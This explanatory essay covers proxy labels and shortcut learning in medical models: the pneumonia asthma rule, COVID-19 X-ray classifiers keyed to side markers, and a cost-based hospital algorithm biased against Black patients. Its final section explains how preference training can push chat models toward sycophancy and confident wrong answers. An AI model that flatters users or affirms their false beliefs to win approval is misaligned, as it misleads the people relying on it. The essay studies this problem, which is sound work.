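Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. Some of these patients could have recovered at home on antibiotics, which costs far less and avoids the dangers of a hospital stay. The Cost-Effective Health Care project, at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a computer model that could identify such patients before a doctor decided whether to admit them.

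Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, fitted eight kinds of model to the records of 9,847 adults and tested them on another 4,352. All 14,199 had been inpatients at one of 78 American hospitals. The inputs were 46 facts about each patient, such as age, breathing rate, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. The label was whether the patient died in hospital, and about 11% did. Of the roughly 30% of test patients the models rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

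One of the project's eight models was a rule learner, a program that derives if-then rules from data instead of taking them from an expert. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) explain in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that accuracy is a poor objective for this task because sending home a patient who then dies is much worse than admitting one who would have recovered anyway. When they weighted the two mistakes equally, the program classified 4,305 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 422 of those died. When they weighted the first mistake 30 times as heavily, it classified 1,521 patients as low-risk, and 15 of those died. Accuracy fell from 90% to 45%, but the death rate in the low-risk group fell to about 1%, which the project's doctors considered good enough to be useful. The program classified patients as high-risk when no rule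 applied to them, so gaps in its rules led to caution.

Two later papers give AUROC figures for these models. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used a second dataset of 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home, and predicted a broader outcome that included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) applied newer methods to the first dataset. Caruana had worked on the original project. In the table, logistic regression is a weighted sum of the inputs converted into a probability, a random forest averages many decision trees, and the additive model is the readable model from the 2015 paper.

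| Model | AUROC for death, 14,199 inpatients | AUROC for death or serious illness, 2,287 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | about 0.86 | 0.863 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Rule learner | not given | 0.851 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | not tested |
| Additive model | 0.858 | not tested |

Caruana and colleagues cite the gap between the neural network's 0.86 and logistic regression's 0.77 to show how much accuracy the project gave up when it rejected the network. That gap probably exaggerates the network's advantage. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients, but only 0.774 when trained on all 1,601 in the training set. The 2005 paper suggests that variable selection may have caused the drop. The performance of the rule learner, which people could also read, was statistically indistinguishable from the network's.

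### The asthma rule

On one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule learner learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia considerably more dangerous, but the rule described a real pattern in the data. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A doctor who relied on the rule and sent such patients home would have denied them the care that kept their death rate low.

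The researchers could delete the rule. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern as a negative weight on asthma, and they could set that weight to zero or make it positive. The neural network in the 1997 study had about 600 weights, none of which represented asthma alone. Its output for an asthmatic patient was a low probability of death, in the same format as its correct predictions. Nobody appears to have found the error by inspecting the network. The researchers inferred that the network must have learned the pattern because the rule learner had.

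The researchers could have tried to repair the network for asthma by retraining it without the asthmatic patients, removing asthma from the inputs, or relabelling those patients as deaths. These fixes were imperfect. Removing asthma, for example, would have left wheezing among the inputs, which could have partly stood in for it. But the researchers worried mainly about errors that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, in which case the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers therefore ruled out the neural network for a clinical trial and went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression.

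Intensive care plausibly explains the low death rate among asthmatic patients, but Caruana and colleagues don't report how many were admitted to it. Asthmatic patients may also have sought help sooner. The paper suggests this as part of the explanation for similar patterns in patients with chronic lung disease and patients with a history of chest pain. Either way, the low death rate would not show that asthmatic patients could safely stay at home.

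### How treatment can reverse a risk

A group at higher risk can have a lower recorded death rate. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 pneumonia patients, and intensive care cuts any patient's risk of death by three-quarters.

| Group | Patients | Risk without intensive care | Risk with intensive care | Share in intensive care | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 90% | 65 (6.5%) |
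| No asthma | 9,000 | 12% | 3% | 10% | 999 (11.1%) |

Of the 1,000 patients with asthma, 900 go to intensive care, where 45 die, and 20 of the other 100 die, for a total of 65 deaths. With the same care, a patient with asthma is about 1.7 times as likely to die as one without, yet the recorded death rate for patients with asthma is little more than half the other group's. A model that predicts a 6.5% risk of death for patients with asthma is well calibrated, since 6.5% of them do die. If the hospital stops sending them to intensive care because the model rates them low-risk, it should expect 200 deaths instead of 65.

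A model that also had data on each patient's treatment could compare 20% with 12%, and 5% with 3%, and rank the groups correctly both times. Real records rarely allow such a simple comparison, because doctors tend to send the sickest patients to intensive care, often because of signs that aren't recorded. The treatment can therefore look harmful even when it saves lives.

The mismatch here is in the labels. The model would be used to predict whether a patient would survive at home, but the labels recorded whether patients survived in hospital. Both Ambrosino and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues (1997) understood the difference and stated that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption is sensible for a 25-year-old with a mild fever, but it fails for patients whose risk is low only because the hospital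 treated them aggressively.

Ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned pneumonia patients to home or hospital, but the 1997 paper rejects this as unethical because some severely ill people would be left at home. It proposes instead to randomise which doctors have access to the model's predictions, then compare how the patients of the two groups of doctors fare.

The second dataset came closer to the deployed task, because hospitals had sent some of its patients home. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues estimated what would have happened if doctors had followed the neural network's advice for the 686 test patients. Doctors had treated 280 of them at home, and five of those (1.8%) died or became seriously ill. The network recommended home treatment for 394, of whom five (1.3%) died or became seriously ill. The researchers calculated that a similar reduction in admissions across American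 emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year.

However, 132 of those 394 patients were treated in hospital. The calculation assumes that each would have done equally well at home, the same assumption that fails for patients with asthma. If hospital care prevented some bad outcomes among them, the figure of five is too low. The paper calls its estimate preliminary and lists this assumption first. It also cites a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors who were given a model's predictions of death used fewer hospital resources without harming patients. Such a model can therefore be useful, at least when a doctor who knows about asthma makes the final decision.

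### Reading an additive model

The 2015 re-analysis by Caruana and colleagues tested whether a model could be as accurate as the best opaque ones while remaining readable. They used a generalised additive model, which works out a separate score for each input and adds the scores up. Unlike logistic regression, it does not force each score to rise or fall in a straight line. Their version also included scores for some pairs of inputs:

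log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + ... + f(age and cancer) + ...

The pneumonia model added up 56 terms, one for each of the 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs, to predict a patient's log-odds of death. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. A doctor can inspect each term as a graph or a coloured grid. For example, a baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds about 0.35 and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1, which brings the total to −0.85, or a risk of about 30%.

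The asthma graph sloped downward, so the model had learned the same pattern as earlier models. A doctor could correct the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing its graph so that asthma raised the predicted risk. The training method keeps the average of each term at zero, so removing one does not bias the model's predictions overall.

The graphs also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. The database used zero for both normal values and missing measurements, and 91% of patients had a zero for heart rate. Patients whose blood urea nitrogen had not been measured also seemed safer, probably because doctors do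 not order this kidney test for people who look well. At a hospital that gave everyone the test, the model would lose that signal and could predict less accurately, even if the patients were identical.

Reading a model only helps if the reader notices what is wrong. The asthma term stood out because it contradicted what every doctor knows, and an equally wrong term that matched their expectations would probably have stayed in the model. The original project also had readable models, but its researchers missed the patterns for lung disease and chest pain. Large models are also harder to read. In the same paper, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that contributed most to the prediction for each of three patients. They also warn against treating the graphs as causal, since adding or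 removing an input can change the other terms.

### COVID-19 classifiers and the source of the image

In early 2020, laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce in some places, while chest X-rays were quick and cheap. Researchers soon published neural networks that appeared to detect the disease in X-rays very accurately. Training these networks required X-rays of infected patients, which were rare, and X-rays of other people, which were available in large public collections. Many teams took the two sets of images from different sources.

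DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a COVID-19 X-ray classifier to find out what it had learned. Their first dataset followed common practice. Its positive images were 408 X-rays of 262 patients, taken from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and its negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Their second dataset was meant to be fairer, because all its images came from the region of Valencia in Spain. But the negatives still came from one hospital there, while the positives came from several hospitals and a later period.

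DeGrave and colleagues trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, with a standard objective, cross-entropy. They trained it on one dataset and tested it first on images held back from that dataset, then on images from the other. It did very well on the first test but lost half of its predictive performance on the second. They measured performance by AUROC, so a near-perfect classifier that lost half of its advantage over guessing would score about 0.75. Performance also dropped sharply when they trained on the Valencia images and tested on the first dataset. This surprised them because they had expected images from a single region to contain fewer misleading differences.

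They then looked for less troubling explanations for the drop. One was that the definition of a positive case had changed. X-rays in scientific papers probably show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have clear lungs. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, but the drop remained, as it did when they used simpler networks. The best remaining explanation was *shortcut learning*, in which a system relies on a feature that happens to predict the label in its training data but has little to do with what its users want to know.

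### Markers, arrows and shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to identify the shortcuts. They began with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body and arrows added to images for publication. The edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart stood out too, although radiologists do not routinely use these to look for COVID-19.

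They next trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of disease, but it also added and removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the network had changed most of the features the classifiers depended on.

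The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the negative image, the log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. In the positive image, they fell by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. Only about four of those swaps raised the negative image's score as much, and none lowered the positive image's score as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures describe particular images, not an average, but changing a letter at the edge of an X-ray should not affect the diagnosis.

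The classifier detected some real disease, but DeGrave and colleagues conclude that this accounted for only a minority of its performance. Their audit covered models they rebuilt from published descriptions, not the original teams' trained networks. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, researchers usually published instructions for making a model instead of the model itself, so the auditors built hundreds of variants to allow for randomness in training.

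These classifiers probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

The problem was widespread. A year into the pandemic, Roberts and colleagues systematically reviewed COVID-19 imaging models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) summarises the result as a lack of clinically viable models and names shortcut learning as a major reason. It treats shortcuts as a continuing problem that is not confined to COVID-19 or to particular network designs. It presents a free tool that checks large collections of X-rays before training and suggests images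 for a person to inspect.

### Why a held-out test missed both errors

Researchers normally test a trained system on examples they kept out of training. This catches a system that has memorised its training set. But if the held-out examples come from the same source, they contain the same misleading patterns, and relying on those patterns improves the system's test score.

Suppose every X-ray of an infected patient has a square side marker and every other X-ray has a round one. A classifier that relies only on the marker will be right on 100% of the held-out images. At a new hospital that uses square markers for everyone, it will classify every patient as infected, and its AUROC will be 0.5. A classifier that relies on the lungs and is right 90% of the time in both places will score lower on the held-out test, so a team that picks its model by that test will choose the one that fails at the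 new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues followed normal practice and kept the version of each network with the highest AUROC on held-out images from the training source, which would have favoured any shortcut that improved the score.

Testing at an outside hospital exposes reliance on the marker, because the new hospital uses different ones, but it does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not seen in training. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a classifier can gain from recognising men in both, and it will pass the outside test for the wrong reason. Patient position also differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both of their datasets. Some of the performance that remained at new hospitals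 may therefore have come from shortcuts too.

Testing the model on data from other hospitals would be almost useless for detecting the asthma error. The data already came from 78 hospitals, and if doctors everywhere treat asthmatic patients aggressively, asthma will predict survival everywhere. Correcting the model would probably lower its measured AUROC slightly, because the corrected model would fit the recorded deaths less well. People had to find the error by reading the model and knowing some medicine. Otherwise it would have shown up only after doctors had begun to follow the model's advice and the care of asthmatic patients had changed.

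### Would more data or a larger model help?

One objection is that these were small models trained on poor data. The pneumonia network had eight hidden units, and the X-ray classifiers were trained on a few hundred positive images. Modern systems are far larger and train on far more data, so they may no longer have this problem.

More data of the same kind does not help. In the invented example, a hospital with ten million patients would still record a death rate of 6.5% for asthma, only with less random error. The project's own results also suggest this. When the 1997 study trained its neural network on samples of increasing size, the error rate hardly fell beyond about 3,000 patients. In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients with thousands of clinical measurements and an AUROC of 0.95, and said it would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand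 and edit it first. That may be too strict as a general rule, since a good randomised trial can show that an opaque model helps patients, though a high score on records like these cannot.

A larger model does not solve the problem either if the shortcut is perfect. When every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, recognising the source gives exactly the same loss on every training image as recognising the disease, so nothing in the training data favours learning the disease, however large the network is. Some techniques prevent a network from using information about an image's source, but here they would also remove the difference between sick and well. The experiments by DeGrave and colleagues fit this argument. Changing the network's design had little effect, and neither did starting from a network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs.

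Current models have one advantage, knowledge from outside the dataset. A language model that has read medical textbooks has probably learned that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and it might answer a doctor's question correctly without any hospital records. But if a hospital then trained it to predict deaths in the hospital's records, the loss would reward it for ignoring that knowledge.

The reply is right that better data can help, if it is closer to the deployed task. Physics World quotes Joseph Janizek, one of the auditors, as saying that changing the data had a very sizable effect while changing the network's design had little. The auditors recommend that each hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, so that its markers and habits no longer reveal the diagnosis. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to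 check a dataset in advance, using networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell positive images from negative ones, the shortcut is present. The check found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Passing the check rules out only the shortcuts it tests for, so a collection could pass on sharpness and contrast and still have a different side marker for each class.

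Even careful data collection would not supply the missing pneumonia labels, because they are for seriously ill patients whom no responsible doctor would have sent home.

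## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Hospitals used a model to find patients who needed extra care. The developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, although, unlike in the pneumonia project, the hospital's records already contained a better label. The model predicted cost accurately, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

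Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access for outsiders when they wrote *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They could see the model's inputs, objective and scores, as well as the later health records of the patients it had scored. Their paper does not name the product, but Government Technology identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro.

### Why cost stood in for need

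Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems want to offer them to the patients who would benefit most. Estimating that benefit directly is hard because it requires predicting how each patient would do both with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they buy software that predicts future need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

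The model's inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The health system in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether the programme would help.

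Cost was a reasonable choice in several ways. Sicker people generally need and receive more care, so cost tends to rise with illness. The programmes also exist partly to save money. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Cost was also the industry's usual measure. The Society of Actuaries compared the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it.

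Spending depends on how much care people get as well as on how ill they are. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than care for white patients. When they matched patients on the specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

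Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. The paper suggests that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors also reduce the care Black patients receive. It cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those with Black doctors took up significantly more of the preventive care they were offered. In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a reply in the same issue of *Science*, Benjamin objects to describing this as a lack of trust among patients when the medical industry has not been trustworthy. She writes that Black patients "do not 'cost less,' so much as they are valued less". On her account, a better label would improve the scores without changing the unequal care behind them.

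Cost understated need for one group in particular. If it had been equally unreliable for everyone, the ranking would have been less precise but would not have favoured either group. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses the term *label bias* for cases where the relationship between a proxy and what it stands for differs systematically between groups.

### Two patients

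A model can predict its label perfectly and still rank patients wrongly. Suppose the programme has one place left and two patients are being considered for it. Patient A has five active chronic conditions but works shifts, lives far from a clinic and misses many appointments. Patient B has three conditions and sees specialists regularly.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 5 | 3 |
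| Actual cost next year | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Prediction from full claims data | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Prediction from diagnoses alone, at $2,000 each | $10,000 | $6,000 |

The model with full claims data predicts both costs exactly, and it gives the place to patient B. A confidence score would not reveal the problem, because high confidence in both cost predictions could be justified. The cruder model is wrong by $5,000 for one patient and $1,000 for the other, yet it ranks the sicker patient first. As with the X-ray side markers, choosing by test accuracy would favour the wrong model.

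The cruder model does better because its inputs don't include how little care patient A has used in the past. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) tested this idea on the cost algorithm's task by training simple and complex models to predict future costs, then checking how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It concludes that when only a proxy label is available, leaving out some inputs can make a model fairer and more accurate at predicting the real goal.

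### The audit

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They first compared the scores with patients' subsequent costs, which the model was trained to predict. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore well calibrated for cost in both groups, and a reviewer who checked only accuracy and calibration against that label would have approved the model.

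Simply comparing average scores or costs by race would also have made the algorithm look fair. Black patients had slightly higher scores on average than white patients (52nd percentile versus 50th) and cost more overall ($8,442 a year versus $7,540). But they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2, so their scores should have been even higher.

The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with a second measure of what the programme was for. They linked each score to the patient's electronic health record and counted the chronic conditions that were active in the year the score was meant to predict. If H is a patient's health and R is the score, a model without this bias satisfies

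average H given R, for Black patients = average H given R, for white patients

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. The programme might have distorted the comparison by improving the health of the people it enrolled, but the researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

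The audit required data on race, even though the model did not use it. Leaving race out of the inputs had not prevented the bias, because the bias came from the label. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a later guide in which Obermeyer and others warn that a model that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. The inputs may still affect how biased the model is. In experiments on several datasets, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels did more harm when the inputs strongly indicated which group a person belonged to.

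As with the asthma error, testing at other hospitals would not have helped if the test had also used cost, because the spending gap was not limited to one hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same bias in models trained on a nationally representative survey to predict high spending.

### Training on other labels

Of the patients who qualified automatically, 17.7% were Black. To estimate the share without the bias, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share to 46.5%. That widely quoted figure comes from a simulation that used each patient's race and actual health, which no model would have in advance, so it is a better measure of the bias than of what a new model would achieve.

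A separate experiment gives better evidence on that. The researchers trained three models on two-thirds of their data, again without race, and changed only the label. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows the share of each outcome in the remaining third of the data that came from the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

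| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group the model selected. That group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending than the group selected by predicted cost, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending. The three models performed similarly on most of these measures, so a developer comparing them by predictive performance alone would have had little reason to worry about which one to use.

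### Replies to the study

Optum, the UnitedHealth business that sells the product, responded in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. It welcomed the finding that the model was "highly predictive of cost", which nobody disputed, but called the researchers' conclusions "misleading". It argued that cost was only one of many pieces of information health systems should use, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

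At this hospital, the judgement of the doctors who used the scores corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Filling the same number of places with the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

Even if a hospital's only goal were to save money, avoidable cost would be a better label than total cost. These programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The model trained on avoidable cost also selected about 50% more Black patients than the total-cost model.

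A more fundamental reply is that every label is a proxy. Health has no single correct measure, and a count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with a model trained to predict diabetes from age, race and body mass index, using doctors' diagnoses as the label. The model underestimated risk for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, because people who see doctors less often have more undiagnosed disease.

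This warning about the replacement label is fair, but it does not justify using cost. If Black patients in the hospital study also had more undiagnosed illness, the real gap in health was larger than the audit found. Some proxies are also much closer to the goal than others, and comparing two with different weaknesses can reveal an error that neither would show alone.

People also disagree about whether to call this a fault in the objective or the data. *No computation without representation* (2020) calls it a "mis-specified objective function", while Obermeyer and colleagues describe the repair as changing the data, "specifically, the labels we give it". Both descriptions fit, as they did for the skin cancer tool trained on biopsy results. Adding more patients labeled the same way would not have helped, and the researchers did not need a new training method to fix the problem.

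### When there is something to compare with

The audit was possible because the hospital already had health records that the developer had not used as the label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates goals that nobody can observe from goals that people could measure but usually don't. True criminal behaviour is in the first group, because police records contain only the crimes police learn about. A detailed assessment of each patient's health needs is in the second group, where the obstacle is practical.

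A small sample of good measurements can be enough to check a model's estimates. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in health care and education about how they chose what to predict. One had estimated pupils' reading ability from their work in an early online lesson, then checked the estimates against formal test scores, which only a small fraction of schools could supply. A hospital could do the same by having nurses assess a few hundred patients in detail and comparing the results with the algorithm's scores.

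Such a sample can mislead if it is unrepresentative, since hospitals tend to test people who already look ill. One of the data scientists abandoned a coeliac disease model for this reason, although it had predicted test results accurately. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops statistical methods for audits in which the outcome of interest is recorded for only some people. Its examples include chronic illness and cost.

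For cases where only proxies exist, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes testing whether a model predicts something it should not. The auditor names one or more acceptable outcomes and one unacceptable one, such as race. The model passes only if its predictions fit every acceptable outcome significantly better than the unacceptable one. In an admissions example, a model passed when the unacceptable outcome was gender but not when it was race. A failure is inconclusive, and the result depends on which outcomes the auditor names. An auditor who named chronic illness as the acceptable outcome and high cost as the unacceptable one might have caught the hospital algorithm's flaw, but one who accepted cost as a stand-in for illness would have repeated the developer's mistake.

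Few teams are likely to examine their target this closely. Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists were often flexible about whether a target measured what they wanted, but several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance, such as an AUROC of 0.7. Judging a target takes several kinds of evidence, rather than a single number like AUROC.

### What the developer and regulators did

The researchers contacted the developer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers described this as a first step and hoped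 to include such improvements in a later version of the product. The result is evidence that changing the label reduces the bias, but it doesn't establish that hospitals received a corrected model.

In a letter of 25 October 2019, New York state officials told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it, Government Technology reports. The problem probably extended well beyond one company. Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the study, said it was "truly inconceivable" that other firms' algorithms did not have the same problem, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

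Guidance for researchers now calls for documenting and justifying the choice of label. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends explaining who chose each label in a dataset and how, and flagging labels that rely on proxies. One of its examples is cost as a measure of need. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes.

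American law addresses a tool's discriminatory results more than the label it was trained to predict. A 2024 federal rule prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these include tools that determine who is eligible for certain care. Health organisations had to comply by May 2025, although the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that changing priorities had made enforcement less certain. A court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but only where they concerned gender identity. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination. A hospital still has to discover that a tool discriminates, and checking the tool's predictions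 against its own label will not always reveal that.

Federal certification rules have also required developers of health software to supply detailed information, known as an AI "model card", about the predictive tools in it. In December 2025, ASTP/ONC, the office that runs the certification programme, proposed a rule titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* that would remove this requirement to reduce costs for developers and providers. Hospitals would then have to rely more on asking developers what their scores predict.

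## Chat models trained on human approval

Developers of chat models use human approval as a proxy for a good answer, much as the hospital algorithm used cost as a proxy for illness. Approval is often a decent guide, because people mark down answers they can see are wrong. When they can't spot the error, a confident wrong answer may get more approval than a hedged correct one, and training then makes confident mistakes more common.

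### From comparisons to a reward

A chat model starts out as a base model, a pure next-word predictor that may respond to a question by simply adding more questions. Developers usually begin by training it on examples of good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Preference training* comes next. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
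2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. The chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Training on human approval is attractive because nobody has to define a good answer. It is very hard to write a formula for a tactful reply, but most people can tell which of two replies is more tactful.

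For the second step, developers widely use the Bradley-Terry formula, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take as their starting point. If r is the reward model's score, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. This is softmax with two classes, so again only the difference between the scores matters.

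Suppose a user asks whether Rome or New York is further north. One answer is that New York is, which is why its winters are so much colder. The other is that Rome is probably slightly further north, with a warning that this may be wrong. Rome is in fact about one degree further north. A hundred people compare the two answers. Twenty know the geography and choose the second. The other 80 go by how the answers sound, and 70 of them choose the first. The confident wrong answer therefore wins 70% of the comparisons. A reward model is trained only to predict people's choices, so one that fits these perfectly scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

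In the third step, the chat model's objective is

average reward − (1/β) × (KL divergence from the starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets how hard training pushes. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the starting model gave the wrong answer 20% of the time and the hedged correct one 80% of the time, training has this effect:

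| β | Factor favouring the wrong answer | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 37% |
| 3 | 12.7 | 76% |
| 5 | 69 | 95% |

Training has turned a 70% majority among the raters into near-certainty in the model, and a user who asks once sees only an assured reply with a plausible reason. A million more comparisons from similar raters would only measure the 70% more precisely, but someone who looked up the two latitudes before choosing would help a great deal. If the model had given the wrong answer only 0.1% of the time before this training, β = 3 would have raised that to 1.3%, so the danger is greatest on questions where the model's answers were already mixed.

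### Why agreement scores well

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier research on sycophancy. Sharma and others examined comparisons Anthropic had collected and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In another study it covers, models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time.

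Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might reward agreement because the agreeable answer seems kinder or because the rater shares the user's mistake. They expect the second effect to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, though they haven't tested this.

They also proved that light preference training increases sycophancy only if, across prompts that contain a false belief, answers that endorse the belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. Agreement can win most comparisons and still not meet this condition. Suppose agreeing answers win nine comparisons by 60% to 40% and lose a tenth by 99% to 1%. The formula turns these percentages into log-odds, and the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins, so the reward slightly favours correction. A few comparisons in which nearly every rater rejects the false answer can therefore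 offset many in which a small majority prefers it.

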